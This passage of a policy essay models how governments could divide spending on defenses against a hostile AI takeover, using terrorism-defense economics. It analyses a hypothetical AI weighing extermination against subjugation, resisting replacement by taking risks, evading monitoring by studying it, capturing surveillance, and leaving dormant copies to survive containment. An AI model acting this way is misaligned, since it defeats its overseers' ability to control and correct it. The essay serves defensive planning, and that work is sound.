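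But suffering raises $d$ above 1 only if there is more of it when humans survive. An AI that exterminates humanity might also create digital minds that suffer, which would make both outcomes worse. On an impersonal view, $d$ would be much higher only if the AI did something terrible on a vast scale *because* humans were alive, such as making huge numbers of suffering copies of them. MacAskill also expects suffering to be less common than missed chances to create something good, and suspects that work on good futures is usually a higher priority, though he is far from certain.

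So $d$ could be above 1, but the case for that depends on a narrower set of scenarios than the case for a $d$ near 1. A $d$ above 1 would also be a better argument for preventing takeover than for leaving people without filters, since an AI can threaten people more easily if they have no filters.

### Whether the survivors stay alive

So far, $d$ has described people who survive a takeover for good, because $f$ already leaves out takeovers in which the AI kills everyone later. But a planner may be able to predict only which method an AI would use to take power. That planner can get the same answer by counting every successful subjugation as disempowerment and adjusting $d$ for the risk of later killing:

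$$d' = s + (1-s)\,d,$$

where $s$ is the chance that an AI which has subjugated people later exterminates them. If $d$ is 0.3, a 20% chance of later killing raises it to 0.44, a 50% chance to 0.65, and a 90% chance to 0.93. The planner should not also subtract these deaths when calculating $f$, or they will count twice.

Greenblatt's estimates suggest a fairly low $s$, about 0.2. Industrial expansion and AIs that want people dead together account for about 19 percentage points of his extinction risk, and both could still cause extinction after a takeover that involved no killing. Many more people could die without humanity going extinct. Greenblatt expects industrial expansion alone to kill about 30% of people on average, with half of those expected deaths in futures where humanity survives.

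These figures cover all takeovers, but an AI that filters have redirected was ready to kill billions of people to win, so it probably had no strong wish to keep them alive. Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85%, the chance of a strong motive at perhaps 30%, and the chance that a slight one isn't enough at about 20%. If a strong motive always protects people, 74% of AIs would spare them from industrial expansion. Without the AIs that have a strong motive, the share falls to 63%. This would raise $s$ only modestly, to about 0.25, because an AI can be willing to kill people to gain power and still be willing to spend a billionth of its resources on them afterward.

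The critic of Greenblatt's estimates who expects people to fight for their lives is much more pessimistic, estimating that the average takeover would kill about 89% of people. The critic expects a takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone, and compares takeovers to airline accidents. Most airline accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles kills some passengers and spares the rest. Similarly, an AI that keeps growing more powerful would soon be able to kill humanity many times over, so it would be unlikely to have just enough power to kill half.

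Filters could produce an AI that takes power without killing and then lets its factories kill people, which the critic thinks few AIs would do. A redirected AI takes the non-lethal route because the lethal one has stopped working, so its choice isn't evidence that it cares about anyone. If the critic is right about everything else, $s$ could be high for such an AI.

Other writers would put $s$ even higher. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone. They compare survival to drinking poison and ending up paralyzed from the neck down. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a ruling AI could have a reason to kill people unrelated to resources, because humans who have built one superintelligent AI might build another,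 and killing them may be easier than watching them forever.

According to one reply in the same discussion, an AI could easily watch the survivors, since several superintelligent AI guards for every human would use far less than a trillionth of its resources. According to another, the greatest danger would come from conflict among AIs, because an AI at war with a rival might take resources that people need to survive if doing so let it move a few days faster. Several AIs that subjugated humanity together could therefore be more dangerous to the survivors than a single AI.

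Postponing death is worth something, but perhaps not much. In AI 2027, two and a half years pass between the loss of control and the killing. That is about 6% of the remaining life of someone who would otherwise have lived 40 more years, and about 0.2% for someone who could have lived 1,400. Filters that only delayed the killing from the start of that period to the end would have very little lasting value unless people used the time to stop the AI, and by then they might be unable to.

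### When estimates of the death toll should change a decision

The critic agrees with Greenblatt that the size of the death toll should rarely change what people do. This is right for general defenses. If better alignment cut the probabilities of extermination and disempowerment by two percentage points each, it would be worth $2 + 2d$. This is 2 if disempowerment does no harm and 4 if it is as bad as extermination, so alignment is valuable either way.

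A choice between specific defenses is more sensitive to $d$. In the invented examples used to define the two rates, filters had an $f$ of 0.5 and secure command systems had an $r$ of 0.2. Each point that the filters cut from the chance of a lethal takeover is worth $1 - 0.5d$, and each point that the command systems cut from the chance of subjugation is worth $d - 0.2$. A point from the filters is therefore worth more than one from the command systems if $d$ is below 0.8, and less if $d$ is above 0.8.

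Suppose the only harm to people now alive is death. Greenblatt's estimates imply that perhaps 35% of them would die after a takeover without killing. The critic's figure of 89% covers takeovers by every route, but it can serve as a pessimistic alternative. If the long-run loss is the same whether or not people survive, these are the results:

| Weight on the long run ($w$) | $d$ if 35% die | $d$ if 89% die | Defense whose point is worth more |
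|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.89 | Filters if 35% die, command systems if 89% die |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.91 | Filters if 35% die, command systems if 89% die |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.99 | Command systems in both cases |

The dispute over the death toll matters to someone who cares mainly about people now alive, because for them filters are worth more only if an AI that takes power without killing is likely to let most people live. Someone who cares mainly about the long run can ignore the dispute, because $d$ is high on either estimate.

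## How displacement changes which defenses are worth buying

Reducing the chance of extermination by one percentage point may cost much more, or much less, than reducing the chance of disempowerment by the same amount. A government with a limited budget has to consider both costs and expect the AI to respond to the government's defenses. Political scientists and engineers have studied the same problem in terrorism. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, worked out how a defender should divide scarce resources when a strategic attacker will look for the weak spot.

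### Leveling the targets

In Powell's simplest case, protecting one site does not protect any other. The defender should spend first on the site that most attracts the attacker, until it is no more attractive than the next one. The defender should then strengthen both together until they are no more attractive than a third, and so on.

Suppose an attack on a port is worth 10 to a terrorist group, an attack on a stadium 7 and an attack on a bridge 4, and each $1 million of protection lowers the value of attacking one site by 1. The first $3 million should go to the port, which makes the port and the stadium equally attractive. The next $6 million should be split evenly between those two, which leaves all three sites worth 4. If the government spent the whole $9 million on the port, the group would attack the stadium, which would still be worth 7.

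Killing and subjugation can take the place of the port and the stadium. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one unit of spending cuts an AI's chance of success by either route by 0.05. For the three AIs in the choice model, where refraining is worth 0.30, leveling gives these costs:

| AI | Chance by killing and by subjugation, undefended | Units against killing before the routes are level | Units needed to deter it |
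|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.60 and 0.25 | It refrains first | 6, all against killing |
| Middle | 0.75 and 0.40 | 7 | 11 (9 against killing, 2 against subjugation) |
| Stronger | 0.90 and 0.85 | 1 | 23 (12 against killing, 11 against subjugation) |

The eighth unit spent on filters achieves nothing against the middle AI unless the government also pays for secure command systems, and even the second unit is wasted against the stronger AI. The filters in the choice model would cost eight units and leave the stronger AI with a 0.85 chance of taking over. Dividing the same eight units to keep the AI's chances equal across routes would reduce its best chance to about 0.68.

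If disempowerment is less bad than extermination, a government should spend slightly more on filters than it takes to make the two routes equally attractive to the AI, so that an AI it fails to deter chooses subjugation. This also guards against reverse displacement, because the defenses of command systems never deter the AI more than the filters do.

These costs hold only if the AI does not try harder as defenses improve. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) found that more protection can change an attacker's effort in either direction. The attacker may put in less effort because an attack has a lower expected gain, or more effort to make up for the lower chance of success. If an AI reacted to filters by working harder on its original plan, each unit would yield less than 0.05.

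### Defenses that cover every route

Powell also considers spending on border defense, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protects all the sites at once if it succeeds. This kind of spending is worth more when there are more equally attractive targets. Once the stronger AI's two routes are equally likely to succeed, lowering its best chance by 0.05 takes two units of specific defense, one for each route. A general defense that lowered the chance of success on every route by 0.05 would be worth up to twice the price of a specific one, or up to five times the price if the AI had five equally good routes. A very capable AI may also have routes that nobody has thought of, which no specific defense will cover.

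But filters are sometimes a better buy than general defenses. The middle AI is much better at killing people than at subjugating them, so the first seven units should go to filters unless a general defense costs the same or less.

Zhuang and Bier similarly conclude that hardening targets against terrorism becomes less cost-effective as the number of targets grows, because the attacker can move to less protected ones. They add that this does not cast doubt on the value of intelligence or border security. In an earlier manuscript, *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), Powell distinguishes disrupting plots already underway from long-term hardening, to which terrorists will adjust. A hostile AI that saw a ten-year ventilation program underway would have plenty of time to adjust to it, but it might have no time to adjust if it lost its electricity halfway through an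 attack.

General defenses can also reduce the number of attackers. *Ecology of Terror Defense* (Keohane and Zeckhauser, 2003) compares terrorism to pollution, because both do harm in proportion to an accumulated stock, whether of terror capacity or of pollutants. Alignment research would shrink the stock of hostile AIs, whereas filters only limit the damage that stock can do.

Zhuang and Bier also raise the possibility of paying the attacker to give up. They worry that people who never planned to attack would pose as terrorists to collect the money, so the defender might have to demand weapons in exchange. An AI could also exaggerate its power to get a better offer, and it may be able to remake any weapon it hands over.

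### When a program also fights natural disease

Powell's framework covers threats that are partly strategic and partly not. His example is public health, which faces both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks. A flu virus cannot respond to filters by switching to another method of attack. So if a biosecurity program leads a hostile AI to switch methods, that reduces only the part of the program's value that comes from stopping hostile AI.

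Let $h$ be that part, as a share of what the program would be worth without displacement, and let $k$ be the fraction of it that survives displacement. The program keeps

$$(1-h) + hk$$

of its value. If hostile AI accounts for 40% of the value and 15% of that part survives, as it does against the stronger AI when the relative loss $d$ is 0.9, the program keeps 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.15, or 66%. The table gives the result for other shares, using the fractions that survive against the stronger AI:

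| Share of value from hostile AI | 72% survives ($d$ = 0.3) | 15% survives ($d$ = 0.9) | −13% survives ($d$ = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 92% | 89% |
| 40% | 89% | 66% | 55% |
| 80% | 78% | 32% | 10% |

In the last column, filters do harm as a defense against AI, but the whole program is still worth something even when hostile AI accounts for 80% of its value. A health agency that wants less flu and asthma can therefore nearly ignore displacement, while a funder concerned only with AI takeover has to consider it because their $h$ is 100%.

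Ethical views affect both $d$ and $h$. Someone who cares mainly about the long-run future will usually have a high $d$, and also a high $h$, because natural pandemics seldom threaten civilization permanently. Both values make the discount large for that person.

Human terrorists can switch methods too, so in principle the value of stopping them also needs a discount, though it should be small. A group that cannot cause a pandemic may plant bombs instead, but bombs would kill far fewer people.

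The shares also differ between measures within a program. According to an article in War on the Rocks, adversaries can now design threats to evade surveillance built for natural pathogens and to defeat stockpiled drugs. Such drugs might be very useful in a natural outbreak but nearly useless against an AI, so their $h$ would be low and displacement would reduce their value only slightly. Sealed shelters are useful almost only in a deliberate attack or an extreme pandemic, so their $h$ is much higher.

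A numerical example from Zhuang and Bier shows how an attacker's other options can change what a defender should buy. With only one target, the defender spends 1 unit protecting it from terrorism and nothing protecting it from natural disasters. When they add a second target worth 30 times as much to the attacker, the defender spends 0.5 protecting the new target from terrorism, 0.4 protecting the old one from natural disasters, and nothing protecting the old one from terrorism. They suggest that the US Department of Homeland Security may therefore have put too much emphasis on terrorism. If subjugation is a hostile AI's best route, a biosecurity budget should likewise shift from shelters toward ventilation that prevents ordinary infections every winter.

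### Not knowing what kind of AI will attack

In Powell's remaining case, the defender is unsure which targets the terrorists prefer. The defender could ask experts how likely each kind of attack is and divide the money accordingly. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security*, a paper on planning against bioterrorism, rejects such fixed probabilities because they make no sense when the attacker can see the defenses and react. If experts thought a hostile AI would probably use a pathogen, and governments bought filters on that advice, the estimate would then be wrong because the AI could see the filters and choose another method.

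A planner can instead work out how each possible AI would respond to each budget. Here are three ways to divide 11 units among defenses against the three AIs. When two options tie, the AI takes the one less bad for people, because a trivial amount of extra spending would ensure that choice.

| Units against killing and against subjugation | Weaker AI | Middle AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 0 | Refrains | Subjugation, 0.40 | Subjugation, 0.85 |
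| 9 and 2 | Refrains | Refrains | Subjugation, 0.75 |
| 6 and 5 | Refrains | Killing, 0.45 | Subjugation, 0.60 |

If the three AIs are equally likely, the total chance of a takeover is 0.42 with filters alone, 0.25 with the 9–2 split and 0.35 with the 6–5 split. If the strongest AI is 80% likely and the others 10% each, these chances are 0.72, 0.60 and 0.53. Spending everything on filters is the worst choice in both cases. In the second case, the 6–5 split gives the lowest chance of takeover, but it leaves the middle AI willing to kill, so it is better than the 9–2 split only if $d$ is above about 0.38.

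Which defenses are worth buying depends on the AI's aims as well as its power. An AI that still needs human labor is unlikely to kill everyone, so command systems should get more of the budget. Spending on them also protects lives against an AI that wants people dead but would subjugate them first. Filters are most important against an AI that can do without people and will use whichever method works.

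### Sorting the measures in RAND's roadmap

In August 2026, RAND published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a study led by the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, whose work the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes. It proposes nine measures against people who might use AI to design and release a biological weapon, from lone individuals to agents of a state. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, the measures have four purposes. A hostile AI was not the study's main concern, but the four can be sorted by what they would do against one:

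| Purpose | Effect on a hostile AI | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Managing access to sensitive information | Lethality-specific, and weak if the AI already knows enough | Less human misuse |
| Disrupting access to materials | Lethality-specific | Less human misuse |
| Detecting signs of misuse | Lethality-specific, but general if it exposes the AI in time | Less human misuse |
| Deterring attacks, partly through public health preparedness | Lethality-specific, with some protection against blackmail | Less human misuse and fewer deaths in natural outbreaks |

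Guerra told Axios that the threat calls for layers of defense that reinforce one another. The layers do reinforce one another against a terrorist who wants to spread disease, because if one fails to keep dangerous data from him, another may keep the materials out of reach. But every layer defends against biological attacks, so an AI that targeted military networks from the start would not encounter any of them. Even detection works as a general defense only if the AI tries a biological attack first.

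*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) arranges its recommendations by the steps in creating a biological threat with AI. This is a good way to find gaps along that route, but it will not show whether an attacker has left it.

This is a reason not to count the whole reduction in biological risk from AI as a reduction in the risk of AI takeover. RAND's measures can still be worthwhile, because most of their value probably comes from stopping human misuse, which leaves $h$ small.

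### Visible and hidden defenses

Governments may also buy the wrong mix for political reasons. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models voters, a government and a terrorist organization that can choose among modes of attack. Some counterterrorism measures, such as airport screening, are visible but work against only one tactic. Others, such as intelligence work, help against many tactics but are hidden from voters. Voters can reward a government only for what they see, so when its priorities differ from theirs, it spends too much on visible measures that terrorists can get around.

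Defenses against AI could suffer from the same bias toward visible measures. Parents would notice an air filter in a classroom, but hardly anyone would notice better monitoring inside an AI company, even if it did more to prevent a takeover.

Like secret filters, monitoring that the AI doesn't know about can stop an attack but can't deter one. Suppose monitoring would catch the middle AI in two thirds of its attempts, cutting its chance of succeeding by killing from 0.75 to 0.25. If the AI knew this, it would refrain.

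Publicizing the monitoring can backfire if the AI uses the information to evade it. If studying the monitoring reduced the share of attempts it caught to a third, the AI would have a 0.50 chance of success and would go ahead. Developers should therefore tell the AI how reliable the monitoring is but not how it works. That might be impossible if AIs help to build and run it. The AIs in AI 2027, for example, would know far more about secret defenses than any voter. The defenses would then lack public support, and the AI could still inspect them.

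### Whether resilience deters a hostile AI

Biosecurity experts increasingly present preparedness as a way to prevent attacks. RAND's roadmap does this, and a Harvard Belfer Center report led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall proposes a strategy of "deterrence by resilience". Gruetzemacher expects resilience and a credible threat of containment to deter a hostile AI too. His argument is brief and has no formal model, but the choice model can be used to test it.

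Containment here means cutting off the data centers, networks, robots, factories and power that an AI depends on. This could do enormous damage to people, so leaders' willingness to do it depends partly on stocks of food and medicine.

Suppose containment would stop 80% of attempts if leaders used it, but there is only a 50% chance they would, so it stops 40% overall. Without filters, the weaker, middle and stronger AIs' best chances of success fall to 0.36, 0.45 and 0.54, and all three still attack. If better preparation raises the chance that leaders use containment to 90%, it stops 72% of attempts. The AIs' best chances then fall to 0.17, 0.21 and 0.25, and all three refrain. On these numbers, Gruetzemacher is right, and food stocks alone change the outcome.

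But containment probably works less well against a more capable AI, which might secure its own power supply or disable the controls. Suppose it works 80% of the time against the weaker AI, 60% against the middle one and 30% against the stronger one, and that leaders are 90% likely to use it:

| AI | Best option and chance of success, containment only | Best option and chance of success, containment and filters |
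|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Refrains | Refrains |
| Middle | Killing, 0.35 | Refrains |
| Stronger | Killing, 0.66 | Subjugation, 0.62 |

Filters alone only redirect the middle AI, and containment alone leaves it willing to kill, but together they deter it. A funder who judged each program separately would therefore undervalue both. Even together, the two programs mainly redirect the stronger AI instead of deterring it. For such cases, Gruetzemacher hopes that security engineering can make regaining control extremely difficult instead of impossible, which amounts to narrowing the capability gap before relying on deterrence.

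Two problems in Gruetzemacher's account could weaken the deterrent even for the middle AI. First, an AI that expects developers to replace it soon may take large risks. If refraining is worth only 0.09, as it was with a 10% risk of shutdown at each step, the middle AI attempts subjugation despite both defenses, because its 0.18 chance of success is worth more. Second, a contained AI might leave dormant copies that restart when the power comes back. If that raised the value of a failed attempt from 0 to 0.20, attempting subjugation would be worth 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.20, or about 0.34, more than the 0.30 from refraining.

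Containment might also displace attacks. Gruetzemacher recommends matching the response to the severity of the incident and reserving a widespread power shutdown for imminent human disempowerment, confirmed with extremely high confidence. Mass death would probably meet that standard, but the small steps of a quiet takeover might not. Leaders might therefore be 90% likely to act against an AI killing people but only 20% likely to act against one quietly taking control, in which case containment would mostly be a lethality-specific defense. Smaller measures that leaders could use on weaker evidence, such as isolating a single data center, would help close this gap.

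### Protecting everyone or stopping the attackers

In his response to AI 2027, Vitalik Buterin wants defense to focus more on "armor the sheep" and less on "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting every possible attacker might require one dominant power to watch everyone, which he considers unworkable in a world without one. He also warns that a powerful AI could take over a centralized defense and use it to attack.

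That warning applies to general defenses that a hostile AI could capture. Suppose worldwide surveillance would catch the middle AI in half of its attempts, cutting its chance of success to about 0.38 by killing and 0.20 by its original non-lethal plan. If the AI also had a one-in-three chance of capturing the surveillance system and ruling through it, that would be a better route to subjugation than its original plan. Filters that stopped it from killing would then no longer be enough to deter it.

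Armor has to cover a whole class of targets to avoid displacement within that class. According to a homeland security paper that Schneier (2008) recommended, protecting targets makes sense only when the entire class can feasibly be protected and losing even one target would have very large consequences. Clean air in every building comes much closer to this standard than guards at a few famous landmarks. But clean air protects against only one kind of attack, whereas Buterin's full program also covers hacking and manipulation.

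Kokotajlo agrees that armor is preferable where people have the choice, but often they don't. For example, societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because making everyone impossible to kill isn't feasible. He thinks the best strategy for superintelligence is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned, though it may be acceptable for weaker ones to be misaligned.

But he does not want a single AI or company to dominate the world. He favors international coordination to govern advanced AI development, and expects it could work even if attackers generally have the advantage. One reader doubted that a binding treaty was likely while China and the United States could both veto UN Security Council resolutions.

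In the leveling example, six units of armor deter the weaker AI and 23 deter the stronger one, which fits Kokotajlo's distinction between stronger and weaker AIs. If the gap grew wider, no feasible amount of armor might deter the stronger AI. Aligning the strongest AI would remove the opponent that takes the most armor to deter, and that AI could help against the rest. Armor would still be worth buying against weaker AIs that these efforts missed.

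Eli Lifland, another of AI 2027's authors, pointed out in the same discussion that whether people can evaluate alignment may matter more than whether they can produce an aligned human-level AI. The leaders in the scenario's race ending believe they have solved alignment, so they would see no reason to pay for defenses against their own AI. Research on detecting misalignment could correct that mistake in time to buy other defenses.
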